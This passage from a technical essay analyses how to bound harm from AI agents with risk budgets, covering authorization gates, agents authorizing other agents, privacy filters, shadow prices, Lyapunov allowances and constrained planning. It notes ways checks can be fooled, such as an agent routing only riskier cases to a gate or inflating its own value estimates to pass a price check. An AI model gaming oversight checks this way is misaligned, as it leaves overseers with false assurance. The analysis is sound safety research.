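The timing of the charge also matters. A gate might charge for every new agent at its creation, in case that agent later asks for real-world authority. Wang compared this with charging only at authorization, in a simulation where a parent creates several candidates and then authorizes the one that looks best. The budget was 5% and each charge was 1%. Charging at creation allowed at most five candidates, while charging only for the selected one allowed any number, and 14 worked best. Average value, after a small deduction for each candidate, was about 6% higher with the later charge. The numbers are artificial, and the comparison assumes that the sandbox prevents the harm.

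As with money, the check shows only whether an action fits within the limit, not whether it is worth the risk. Wang shows that in a simplified planning model, the best policy applies a penalty to each unit of risk. Under suitable conditions, an agent should authorize further agents only while the extra value per unit of risk is at least that penalty. Tightening the limit tends to raise the penalty, and the least valuable authorizations are dropped first.

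### When the charges are too low

The theorem guarantees a limit on realized harm only if every charge is at least as large as the true risk. Wang assumes this and doesn't show how to achieve it. A score from a trained monitor isn't enough by itself, even if the monitor is right on average.

Suppose half of all candidate actions are harmless and the other half each carry a risk of 2*r*. A monitor that reports *r* for every candidate is correct on average. But the agent that selects actions may be able to tell the two halves apart, and may send the gate only the suspicious or difficult cases, which each carry a risk of 2*r*. If *r* is 0.01%, the gate approves 100 of these actions and records a total risk of exactly 1%, while the true chance of at least one serious error is about 2%.

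Selection can concentrate risk even when nobody is looking for risky cases. If a purchasing agent always picks the cheapest offer, and fraudsters attract buyers with low prices, the agent will pay fraudulent sellers more often than average. In a tree of agents, each level can select again. If one candidate in eight carries all the risk, three rounds that each keep the riskier half leave a group whose average risk is eight times the original average.

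The proof also works if *I*<sub>*i*</sub> contains only the information available to the gate, even if that doesn't include which signal the agent used, as long as the charge is right on average among the actions that agents actually select. In the example, a gate that can't distinguish the two halves but accounts for how the agent chooses would charge 2*r*.

The owner has to measure errors among selected actions, not among all candidates, so the roughly 30,000 error-free actions that support counting each action as a 0.01% risk must all be selected ones. A new model, a change in the selection rule or a new kind of fraud can make the old measurements useless.

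Shared defects are another reason why charges may be too low. Suppose all the agents run on the same model, and there is a 2% chance that it has a flaw that will certainly cause a serious error. Without the flaw, errors are independent and the chance of at least one is 0.5%. The total chance is then

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.005 \approx 2.5\%$$

Testing that assumes independent errors might find only the 0.5%. Making each agent more careful can reduce that part, but the total never falls below 2%.

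This is compatible with the theorem, which allows errors to depend on one another in any way, as long as the charges account for the flaw. If the flaw would always appear in the first action, the charge for that action must be at least 2%, and a gate with a 1% budget has to block it. A gate with a large enough budget could allow the action. If it went well, the flaw would be ruled out, and later charges could be small.

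### When agents authorize other agents

An agent with real-world authority may be able to pass that authority on to other agents. Wang models this as a branching process, which biologists use to study the survival of family lines. Each authorized agent creates *m* candidates on average, and each candidate receives authority with probability *s*. Each authorized agent therefore authorizes an average of *R* = *ms* others. Each authorized agent also has a probability *p* of causing a serious harm, independently of the others.

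Let *h* be the chance that the whole tree causes no harm. For that to happen, the first agent must cause none, and neither may the tree below any agent that it authorizes. If the number of newly authorized agents follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, this gives

$$h = (1-p)\,e^{R(h-1)}$$

The chance of harm is 1 − *h*, where *h* is the largest solution between 0 and 1. How it behaves depends on whether *R* is below, at or above 1:

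| *R* | Chance of any harm if *p* = 0.5% | Chance of any harm if *p* = 0.001% | As *p* gets very small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% | Falls in proportion to *p* |
| 1 | 9.68% | 0.45% | Falls in proportion to the square root of *p* |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% | Levels off at about 51.10% |

When *R* is below 1, chains of authorization die out. The average number of authorized agents, including the first, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*). For *R* = 0.6 that is 2.5 agents, so the total risk is about 2.5 times the risk from one agent. When *R* is exactly 1, chains still die out eventually, but some get very long first.

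When *R* is above 1, the tree may never stop growing, and it then contains endless chances for harm. At an *R* of 1.4, the tree grows forever in about 51% of cases. Making every agent 500 times safer, as in the table, lowers the total risk by less than one percentage point. Bringing *R* below 1 helps much more, and it doesn't require fewer candidates. If each agent creates three candidates, *R* stays below 1 as long as fewer than a third of them receive authority on average.

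The 51% floor exists only because trees in the model can grow forever. If a depth limit stops the process after ten generations of descendants, a tree with *R* = 1.4 has about 99 authorized agents on average. By the union bound, the total risk is then at most about 0.1% if *p* is 0.001%, and at most 49% if *p* is 0.5%. With a depth limit, safer agents reduce the total risk, but the limit alone doesn't make that risk acceptable. Wang treats the model as a diagnostic, not as a description of real systems, whose failures are unlikely to be independent.

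The running-total check works for any value of *R*. With a 1% budget and valid charges of 0.01%, it refuses the 101st request however fast the tree is growing. A planner could instead keep the average total charge at or below δ, which is all the proof requires. With the same figures, this means keeping *R* at or below 0.99. But the planner would have to know *R*, and a single tree could still contain far more than 100 authorized agents.

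### Privacy budgets

Differential privacy, a method for limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person, has a well-developed theory of such budgets. The owner of a database adds random noise to each answer. Consider two databases, *x* and *x*′, that differ in one person's record. A query *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta$$

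and the same is true with the databases swapped. Here ε is the charge for privacy loss and δ is a small failure probability. If ε is 0.01 and δ is zero, no answer is more than about 1% likelier under one database than under the other. A single answer reveals almost nothing about the person, but 1,000 answers might reveal a lot.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, describe two ways to work out the total. Basic composition adds up the charges, so 1,000 queries at 0.01 come to 10. That is a weak guarantee, because some sets of answers could be *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times likelier under one database. Advanced composition allows a small extra failure probability δ̂. For *k* queries with the same ε, the total is

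$$\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)k + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\hat\delta)}$$

With δ̂ at one in a million, the total for the same 1,000 queries is about 1.76, which corresponds to a factor of about 6. Basic composition would allow only 176 queries within a budget of 1.76.

Each answer is slight evidence for one database or the other, and over many answers most of this evidence cancels out, so the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries. A limit on serious harm allows no similar gain, because a good order doesn't undo an earlier payment to a fraudster. As the 0.995% figure shows, the union bound is already close to exact for independent errors at a 1% limit. Even in the privacy theorems, the failure probabilities of the separate queries add up.

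Both theorems let an analyst choose each query after seeing earlier answers, but the analyst has to fix the number of queries and the privacy loss allowed for each in advance. An analyst who wants to set these along the way needs what Rogers and colleagues call a privacy filter, a rule that stops the queries before the total loss exceeds a preset limit. They prove that adding up the allowed losses as the analyst sets them gives a valid filter.

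They also warn against putting those charges into the advanced formula without a new proof. Their counterexample shows that no running estimate that the analyst can consult at any time (a "privacy odometer") can match the advanced formula in every case. The formula is reliable when the analyst fixes the number of queries beforehand. But an analyst who watches the evidence build up can stop when it is unusually strong, and a long series offers many such moments.

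A preset budget makes the problem easier. Rogers and colleagues' filter needs a budget of about 2.6 for the 1,000 queries. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to about 1.71, which matches a slightly sharper version of advanced composition, so choosing charges along the way requires almost no extra budget here. As in Wang's theorem, each charge must be valid given everything that came before. The proof by Whitehouse and colleagues tracks the sum of the squared charges instead of the number of queries, so a few large charges use up the budget faster than many small ones that add up to the same total.

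Adaptive choice does cause problems when a charge is more than a single number. A single ε can overstate what a query reveals, so more exact methods give each query a curve showing how well an attacker could tell the two databases apart at each rate of false alarms. The obvious filter combines the curves of all queries so far and stops when the result crosses a preset curve. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) shows that this filter can fail, even for a kind of query standard in private machine learning.

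In the paper's example, the analyst makes a first query and can then continue in either of two ways. Each continuation would fit the budget if the analyst had committed to it in advance. But the two curves cross, so each continuation reveals more than the other at some false-alarm rates. If the analyst uses the first answer to choose between them, the analyst can learn more than the budget allows, even though the recorded total stays within it either way.

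*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, apart from some degenerate cases, the filter is safe for every budget only if all combinations of the permitted queries can be ranked from least to most revealing. Curves that cross can't be ranked this way, but probabilities of harm are single numbers and always can be, so a running total of valid risk charges doesn't have this weakness. The paper also shows that, for the most widely used version of the filter, the true ε and δ can exceed the intended values, but only by a factor that grows slowly (poly-logarithmically) with 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds.

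## Limits on an expected total

The office limits expected return fees to $20 a month, so fees in a single month may exceed $20. A running-total check would also meet this limit, but it would count every order at its worst-case fee and block many orders that the limit allows. Two other methods take advantage of the looser limit. One applies a penalty to each unit of harm, and the other gives each state an allowance for all the harm still to come.

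### A price on harm

With a price λ, an action passes if its value is greater than the price times its expected harm:

$$v(a) > \lambda\, h(a)$$

Economists call λ a shadow price, and mathematicians call it a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the agent considers five orders in a month. An order's value is its worth to the office minus its purchase price.

| Order | Value | Expected return fee | Value per dollar of fee |
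|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | $30 | $2 | 15 |
| Printer | $60 | $6 | 10 |
| Chairs | $48 | $8 | 6 |
| Headsets | $20 | $5 | 4 |
| Rug | $18 | $9 | 2 |

All five together have expected fees of $30. At a price of 5, the lamp, the printer and the chairs pass, with expected fees of $16 and a total value of $138. At a price of 3, the headsets pass too, and expected fees rise to $21.

When the price is exactly 4, the headsets' value equals the charge for them, so buying them and leaving them are equally good. If the agent breaks this tie at random and buys the headsets 80% of the time, the expected fees are 16 + 0.8 × 5 = $20 and the average value is $154. Without randomizing, the highest value it can get within the limit is $138.

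No other policy within the limit beats $154. Let *V* and *H* be the expected value and harm of the randomized policy, and *V*′ and *H*′ those of any policy with *H*′ ≤ 20. The randomized policy maximizes value minus 4 times harm, so

$$V' - 4H' \le V - 4H \quad\Rightarrow\quad V' \le V - 4(20 - H') \le V$$

The same argument works for any price that isn't negative, as long as the policy uses exactly the whole budget.

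Many actions also affect what happens later. A cheap printer may need cartridges that the office often sends back. The agent then has to compare whole futures, and picks the action with the largest

$$Q_v(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_h(s,a)$$

where the two *Q* terms are the expected value and expected harm from this action onward.

A penalty on risk has the advantage of keeping the checks independent of each other. Ten agents can apply the same penalty without sharing a balance, so they don't need the constant contact that a shared budget requires. Wang's planning model uses a penalty of this kind for risk and a second one for computing.

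The drawback is that no check compares the total with the limit. At a price of 1, all five orders pass because each is worth more than its charge, but the expected fees are 50% over the limit. The agent's log still looks normal. The right price can also change from month to month. If three more orders as good as the printer become available, they all pass at a price of 4 and add $18 to the expected fees. Whoever sets the price therefore needs a forecast of which orders will be available.

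### Finding the price

The usual way to find the price is to start with a guess, raise it after a period with too much harm, and lower it after a period with less than the limit allows:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(H_k - B)\big)$$

*H* is the expected harm in period *k*, *B* is the budget and η sets the size of the steps. Suppose the five orders are available every month, η is 0.1 and the price starts at 1. In the first month all five pass, the fees are $10 over budget, and the price rises to 2, which is just enough to block the rug. The fees are now $21, still $1 over budget, so the price rises by 0.1 a month for 20 months until it reaches 4 and blocks the headsets as well. The fees then drop to $16 and the price falls to 3.6.

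From then on, the price cycles through 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0, and the agent buys the headsets in four months out of five. Expected fees average exactly $20 a month, but they are still $21 in most months, and the office paid $30 too much while the price was still rising. A larger η would bring the price to this cycle sooner but make it swing more widely. If the price were updated using actual fees instead of expected ones, it would also vary by chance.

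Knowing the right penalty per unit of harm is not enough to identify the right policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that many policies can tie for best under that penalty, including some that break the limit. It compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays at random, where every strategy does equally well but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

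The post also simulates a tiny problem in which the best policy picks each of two actions half the time. When the price moved faster than the policy, the policy settled at one half. When the policy moved faster, the price settled but the policy kept swinging between always choosing one action and always choosing the other. According to the post, nearly all learning papers that separate the two speeds have the policy move faster. It also notes that randomizing can be hard to justify to a customer who asks why the system treated them as it did.

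*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where no fixed weighting of the constraints in the reward produces the required behaviour. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a neutral zone between them. Choosing at random between the permitted moves achieves this. But if visiting one region brings more reward than visiting the other, the agent has no reason to go to the less rewarding one. If the rewards are equal, visiting both is at best one of many equally good options.

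Their solution is to keep adjusting the prices for as long as the agent acts. They prove that the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one, provided that the best policy for each set of prices is available and that some policy meets the requirements by some margin. The value falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. But the proof doesn't apply if the adjustments stop and the agent keeps its latest policy. In the office example, an owner who froze the price at 3.9 would have expected fees of $21 every month.

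### How well learned prices work

The standard method adjusts the penalty on harm using only the excess built up so far, so it can keep correcting for too long. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, make the penalty also respond to the current excess and to how fast the harm is changing. They report less overshoot and better results on a standard set of simulated tasks.

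A larger comparison is less encouraging. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) report 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks. They compared the best of 25 fixed penalty weights with the standard adjustment and with Stooke and colleagues' version. The four navigation tasks were each tested at two limits, giving eight settings. At the end of training, average harm was over the limit in four of these settings with the fixed weight, three with the standard adjustment and four with Stooke and colleagues' version.

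Some of these excesses were small, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25. But in one task with a limit of 10, the newer adjustment ended at 27.5 while the standard one ended at 9.1. These figures come from the last 5% of training, so a bad start doesn't explain the excesses. No method was consistently best. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both adjustments as special cases of a more general controller and reports less oscillation, but so far only in simulation.

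### An allowance for each state

The allowance method comes from Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Control theorists use Lyapunov functions to track the energy that a system loses as it settles down. Chow and colleagues track harm instead. Each state *s* has an allowance *L*(*s*) for all the harm still to come. It is never negative, it is zero at the end of the task, and in the starting state it is at most *B*. An action passes if its expected harm plus the expected next allowance fits in the current one:

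$$h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[L(s') \mid s,a\big] \le L(s)$$

The original condition averages over the actions a policy might take in a state. Testing each action separately is stricter, so the guarantee still holds.

Suppose the agent's allowance is $20 and it proposes an order with an expected return fee of $3. The next allowance can then average at most $17. If the supplier has an even chance of delivering on time, the next allowance could be $25 if it does and $9 if it doesn't. The allowance can rise in some cases, as long as it falls on average by at least the expected fee.

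To prove that the limit holds, average the test over everything that might have happened before step *t*:

$$\mathbb{E}[h_t] \le \mathbb{E}[L(s_t)] - \mathbb{E}[L(s_{t+1})]$$

Now add this up over the first *k* steps. Each allowance in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} h_t\Big] \le L(s_0) - \mathbb{E}[L(s_k)] \le B$$

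The last step is true because the first allowance is at most *B* and the later one isn't negative. The argument works for every *k*, so it covers the whole task.

The check ignores past fees unless the state records them. After an unlucky $40 return, the agent continues with the allowance for its current state, even though that month's expected total is now above $20.

### Building the allowances

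Someone still has to choose *L*. Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that is known to meet the limit. Let *D*(*s*) be the baseline's expected harm from state *s* onward and *T*(*s*) its expected number of remaining steps. *D* is already a valid allowance, but it leaves almost no room for anything riskier than the baseline. So they add the unused part of the budget as slack. If the slack is the same at every step, the largest possible amount is

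$$\epsilon = \frac{B - D(s_0)}{T(s_0)}, \qquad L(s) = D(s) + \epsilon\, T(s)$$

Suppose a robot is allowed to drive over an average of five obstacles per trip, and a cautious route hits two in 30 steps. The slack is (5 − 2)/30 = 0.1 obstacles per step, and the starting allowance is 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.

Later, the robot is on clear ground at a point where the cautious policy would hit one more obstacle on average and take 12 more steps. Its allowance there is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. One shortcut leads to a point from which the cautious policy would hit 1.15 obstacles on average in 8 steps. The allowance at that point is 1.95, which is below 2.2, so the shortcut passes. Another shortcut also leaves 8 steps but 1.5 expected obstacles, which gives an allowance of 2.3, so it fails.

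The procedure can then be repeated with the improved policy as the new baseline. Chow and colleagues prove that each new policy stays within the limit and does at least as well as the one before. They prove that the result is optimal only under the assumption that the baseline is already close to the best policy, which is hard to verify.

The five office orders show how the method can get stuck. The baseline is to order nothing, which has no fees. With five decisions and constant slack, each order gets $4 of expected fees. The agent can always buy the lamp, but it can buy the printer only two-thirds of the time and the chairs only half the time. The average value is $118. More rounds raise it close to $129, with about $4.50 for each order except the lamp, which needs only $2. By then no slack is left, and the method can't move the rug's share to the printer.

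The best allowances would give the lamp $2, the printer $6, the chairs $8, the headsets $4 and the rug nothing. These are the amounts the agent uses at a price of 4. Finding good allowances can take as much work as solving the whole problem.

### The grid experiments

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a grid of 25 by 25 squares. Each move carried a penalty of 1 and reaching the destination brought a reward of 1,000, which favored short routes. Each step on an obstacle counted as one unit of harm, and the limit was five units on average. The robot moved in a random direction 5% of the time. The researchers varied the share of squares with obstacles from zero to half and averaged the results over 20 trials.

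In the planning tests, the algorithms were given all the probabilities. The baseline was the policy with the fewest expected obstacle hits. The planners chose the slack with the largest sum over all states, rather than constant slack. This puts all the slack on the state that the baseline visits least.

Policy iteration with allowances stayed within the limit at every obstacle density and performed well. Value iteration, a related method, also stayed within the limit but did worse on crowded grids. Four older methods with stricter local tests stayed within the limit but barely improved on the baseline. Penalizing harm gave nearly the best results on most grids but exceeded the limit as obstacles became more common.

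Chow and colleagues blame numerical problems for the failures of the penalty per unit of harm. Those failures are weak evidence against such penalties in general, because the right penalty meets the limit exactly, given known probabilities and random tie-breaking. Linear programming, an exact method, can find that solution, but it needs much more computation than allowances, so Chow and colleagues favour allowances.

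They also ran tests in which the robot had to learn from experience, with limits of one and five. Once the allowance methods found a safe policy, their later policies stayed safe for the rest of training. The penalty version often earned less reward and was more likely to break the limit, even though they had chosen its penalty through an extensive search. Because the robot started from a random policy, these tests don't show that the methods are safe from the first trip.

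### Later work on allowances

The guarantee is weaker with neural networks because they only estimate the allowances. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extended the method to continuous actions such as steering angles and tried it on a real robot indoors. One version corrects the network's parameters after each update, and the other corrects each action. The researchers promise "near-constraint satisfaction" and add a safeguard that reduces harm when a policy goes over the limit.

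Kushwaha and Biron (2026) list several open problems in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*. Sometimes no action passes the check, or the set of passing actions is so small that rounding errors matter. Corrections can slow learning and make the agent too cautious. A learned allowance may look valid in the situations the agent trained on but fail elsewhere. They also list the need for a safe policy at the start.

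Some newer methods account for the harm already done. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) includes the remaining budget in the state, so an action that is safe when the remaining budget is large can be unsafe when it is small. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) add the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further harm if the agent took the proposed action and then switched to a safe fallback policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the agent uses the fallback instead. They prove that, with high probability, the expected total stays within the limit throughout learning if the model's error bounds are correct and the fallback is safe under every model the agent considers plausible.

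The theorem looks too strong when outcomes are random. Suppose two orders each have a 50% chance of a $38 return fee, the limit is $20, and the fallback is to order nothing. The first order passes because its expected fee is $19. If no fee follows, the second order passes for the same reason. On average the office pays 19 + 0.5 × 19 = $28.50, even though every check was correct. The theorem's stated conditions don't seem to rule out cases like this, but the allowance test does. After the first order, the next allowance can average only $1, so the agent doesn't get the full $20 again each time it avoids a fee.

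### What the checks need to know

A price check needs the expected value and the expected harm of each action, including later effects. An allowance check doesn't need the value, but needs the probability of each next state and a baseline known to be safe.

Errors in the estimates carry over to the total. If true return fees are 25% higher than the agent estimates, the expected total is $25 when the agent calculates $20. If the robot's model understates harm by 0.05 obstacles at each of 30 steps, the true average could be 6.5 obstacles instead of 5.

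### Does a price turn a prohibition into a fee?

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation", which sounds more like a fee than a limit. When λ is 4, an order worth $10,000 with an expected return fee of $1,000 passes, although it uses 50 months of budget at once. The owner may be happy with that trade. If the harm were injuries, few people would accept a rule that allows any number of them for enough profit. An agent that estimates the value of its own orders could also get any order approved by overestimating that value.

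Defenders of prices can reply that every limit above zero already implies a trade-off. With a limit of $15 on the five orders, the right price is 6, and with a limit of $25 it is 2. An owner who picks $25 accepts trades that an owner who picks $15 refuses, even if neither has thought about a price. Spoor and colleagues likewise read the price off a graph, as the extra reward from one more unit of permitted cost. Where the curve is nearly flat, a stricter limit reduces the reward only slightly, which the owner may want to know.

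The reply is right about how owners choose limits, but it doesn't make a fixed price a safe substitute for a limit. Once the $10,000 order is available, the right price rises from 4 to 10, where that order ties with the printer. An agent that also buys the lamp could then place the large order at most 1.8% of the time, whereas a price fixed at 4 would let it through every time. Adjusting it wouldn't prevent this, because the price would rise only after the money was spent.

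Allowances handle this case better because the test doesn't depend on value. An expected fee of $1,000 never fits in a $20 allowance, however valuable the order is. But a small chance of a very large loss can still pass, as it can with any limit on an expected amount.

For harms that must never happen, a block works better than a penalty. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares the two on simulated machines whose controller decides how long to wait between commands. When a check predicted a violation, one version overrode the action and the other only added a penalty. The override version had no violations, by design. At its best point in training, the penalty version had almost none on one machine, but a rate of 8% on a pendulum and 35% on a small drone. By the end of training, those two rates had risen to 43% and 59%. The penalty version also had to send commands more often on all three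 machines, so it didn't perform better in these tests either.

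## Limits on a long-run rate

The office's third limit allows at most 5% of orders to be wrong in the long run. Taken literally, it can't block any single order, because any bad start stops mattering eventually. A check therefore has to enforce something stricter. One option is to keep the number of wrong orders *V* under a line that rises with the number of orders *n*:

$$V_n \le 1 + 0.05\,n$$

The agent may place an order that could be wrong only if the error rate after *n* orders, counting that one as wrong, would be at most 5% + 1/*n*. This limit approaches 5% as *n* grows. If the first order is wrong, the owner must confirm each of the next 18 before the agent can risk another error. If the agent stops ordering instead, *n* never grows and the agent remains unable to place uncertain orders. After 1,000 right orders, the check would allow the next 53 to all be wrong.

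This check enforces a hard limit on the rate, but many planning methods limit only the expected rate. With those methods, it is less clear whether an agent partway through a plan should still apply its original limit.

### Haviv's example

Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the best plan under an expected limit can look wrong partway through. In an adapted version of the example, the office is about to get a new ordering system, and the expected share of wrong orders must not exceed 12.5%. There is a 50% chance that the system is bad, in which case it earns nothing and gets 20% of orders wrong whatever the agent does. If the system is good, the agent makes a permanent choice between two suppliers. Supplier A earns $10 a day and gets at most 5% of orders wrong, while Supplier B earns $20 a day and gets 10% wrong.

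Suppose the office gets the good system. Supplier B's 10% is below 12.5%, and B earns twice as much. But a plan to choose B has an expected error rate of

$$0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 15\%$$

so the limit forbids it. The agent has to choose A because of a system that the office didn't get.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work out which limit the agent is really under at that point. Let *L* be the original limit, *p* the chance of reaching this point and *g* the expected rate if the agent doesn't reach it. The rate from here on can be at most

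$$L' = \frac{L - (1-p)\,g}{p} = \frac{12.5\% - 0.5 \times 20\%}{0.5} = 5\%$$

They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the plan that was best at the start is still best here if the agent applies the revised limit of 5%. It might not be best under the original limit of 12.5%.

### Squander or save

The revised limit can also be far too loose. In a second example from Chong and colleagues, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, on average, and has a small chance ε of winning the lottery. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a full set of numbers:

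| Situation | Choice | Enjoyment | Share of time broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | Squander the money | 50 | 100% |
| Wins | Save it | 30 | 5% |
| Loses | Buy a yacht | 20 | 40% |
| Loses | Don't buy one | 10 | 20% |

If the person doesn't buy a yacht after losing, the revised limit after a win is 20% + 10%/ε, where ε is the chance of winning. With a 1% chance, the limit is 1,020%, so the winner may squander everything. The limit is this loose because a win is so unlikely that what follows it barely affects the average. For any chance of winning up to one in eight, the limit is at least 100% and therefore has no effect.

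The example assumes that the person can't decide by flipping a coin. If coin flips were allowed and the chance of winning were 1%, the best plan would be to save after a win and buy the yacht about half the time after a loss. Under that plan, the person goes broke 30% of the time on average, but 40% of the time after losing and buying the yacht.

### Should a branch that didn't happen count?

The case for supplier B has four steps:

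1. Once the office has the good system, the bad system's 20% can no longer happen.
2. A decision shouldn't depend on events that the agent knows can't happen.
3. Leaving the bad system out, supplier B meets the 12.5% limit and earns more than A.
4. So the agent should choose B.

The second step, which is one definition of *time consistency*, is the questionable one. Suppose the owner runs 1,000 such offices. About 500 get the bad system, and if all the others choose B, about 15% of all orders go wrong. For this owner, the bad branch happened in those 500 offices, and the other offices have to make up for it. An owner with a single office has no other offices to make up for, and so has much less reason to hold the agent to 5%.

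One reply to the puzzle is to accept the revised limit and carry it forward. Chow and Pavone do this with a simple update. If *D*(*s*) is the plan's expected harm from state *s* onward, then

$$L_{t+1} = L_t + D(s_{t+1}) - D(s_t)$$

The agent never has a reason to abandon its plan, but the update doesn't prevent squandering. Chow and Pavone report that their method saves after a win when the chance of winning is 10%, but this seems to be a mistake. Squandering after a win and skipping the yacht after a loss gives 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%, which is within the limit, and raises average enjoyment from 12 to 14. With that plan, the update sets the limit after a win at 102%, so squandering is still allowed. A check based on revised limits also needs the probabilities and error rates of branches that never happened, which an overseer who sees only the present action won't have.

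Haviv preferred to require the limit on every path, which *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* defines as keeping the long-run average within the limit with probability one. The paper notes that the two kinds of limit are equivalent for some classes of problems but differ in many others. Squandering now breaks the limit, because 100% is more than 30% however unlikely the win was. In a variant by Chong and colleagues where a lottery winner can afford a yacht, the path-by-path limit lets the winner buy one and stops the loser, which seems right. But as Haviv also points out, no plan qualifies in Haviv's own example, because there is a 50% chance that the office ends up at 20% whatever the agent does.

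Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the present decision controls. The 12.5% limit would apply to suppliers A and B but not to the bad system, so the agent could choose B. Squandering would still fail. But the owner no longer gets the original limit, since the expected error rate is 15%. If the agent has some influence over which system the office gets, that earlier choice would also need its own limit, and Chong and colleagues don't say how to set it.

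I would expect most owners to want different answers for the two examples.

 Whichever rule they pick, they have to decide whether the limit protects an average over many runs or each run separately.

### Limits that apply at every step

A later answer keeps the limit on expected harm but reapplies it at every point the agent can reach. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach for limits on a total and illustrates it with a rover in a cave. Tunnel A is more rewarding than tunnel B but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks causes 10 units of damage. The limit on expected damage is 5 units. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so the expected damage in tunnel A is 8 units after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one.

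These average to 5, so under an ordinary expected limit the rover may enter tunnel A even after a "rocky" reading. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". Their rule requires, at every step,

$$\text{expected cost of past actions} + \text{expected cost still to come} \le \text{original limit}$$

After a "rocky" reading, 8 is more than 5, so the rover has to take tunnel B. The rule deducts the harm expected from each past action when the rover chose it, so a lucky outcome doesn't refill the allowance.

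In six simulated problems, a standard planner for expected limits broke this stricter rule in 36% to 75% of runs. The new planner never broke it but earned less in all six problems. In a simplified version of the cave, the standard plan earned 12 and the new one earned 10. A third agent used the standard planner but replanned at every step with its remaining allowance, and earned only 6.12. It entered situations that were worth entering only if it later took the risky option, but then didn't take it.

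The rule still limits an average, so the rover can exceed 5 units on an unlucky run. The planner can limit only one quantity and may run forever without finding a plan. In Haviv's example, the rule would fail in the same way as the path-by-path limit, because no choice lowers the bad system's 20% to 12.5%.

### Alpha-investing

The rising line for wrong orders works only if the agent soon learns which orders were wrong. Statisticians can limit an error rate without ever learning which decisions were errors. They would treat each proposed order as a test of the hypothesis that the order is wrong. The agent gathers evidence, such as the seller's record, and calculates a *p*-value, the chance of seeing evidence at least this reassuring if the order were wrong. It places the order if the *p*-value is no higher than a threshold. In statistical terms, every placed order is a *discovery*, and every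 placed order that is wrong is a *false discovery*.

A fixed threshold of 5% doesn't keep the share of placed orders that are wrong at 5%. If 1,000 proposed orders are all wrong, about 50 pass, and every order the agent places is wrong. Dividing the 5% equally among the 1,000 tests would limit the probability of any error to 5%, but each threshold would be 0.005% and few good orders would pass.

Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, let the budget grow. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery earns some back. Let α be the target rate, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> the threshold for test *t*, and *W* the remaining budget, which starts at α in this version:

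$$W_t = \begin{cases} W_{t-1} + \alpha & \text{if } p_t \le a_t \\[4pt] W_{t-1} - \dfrac{a_t}{1-a_t} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent may choose any threshold whose charge, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>/(1 − *a*<sub>*t*</sub>), fits in the remaining budget. Suppose α is 5% and the agent always risks half of what it has:

| Test | Budget before | Charge if it fails | Threshold | *p*-value | Order placed? | Budget after |
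|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 2.50% | 2.44% | 30% | No | 2.50% |
| 2 | 2.50% | 1.25% | 1.23% | 0.4% | Yes | 7.50% |
| 3 | 7.50% | 3.75% | 3.61% | 2% | Yes | 12.50% |
| 4 | 12.50% | 6.25% | 5.88% | 5.5% | Yes | 17.50% |
| 5 | 17.50% | 8.75% | 8.05% | 30% | No | 8.75% |

The agent earns another 5% of error allowance for every order it places, including wrong ones, because it doesn't know which orders are wrong. These increases would break a limit on the probability of making any error at all. They are acceptable here because the limit is on the share of orders that are wrong, and each order placed also increases the total number of orders.

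If *V* is the number of wrong orders placed and *R* the number of all orders placed, the rule guarantees

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[V]}{\mathbb{E}[R]+1} \le \alpha$$

To prove it, follow the quantity *M* = α(*R* + 1) − *V* − *W*, which starts at zero. If a proposed order is right, *M* stays the same when the agent places it and rises by the charge when it doesn't. If the order is wrong, placing it lowers *M* by 1 and rejecting it raises *M* by *a*/(1 − *a*). The chance of placing a wrong order is at most *a*, so the average change is at least

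$$(1-a)\cdot\frac{a}{1-a} - a = 0$$

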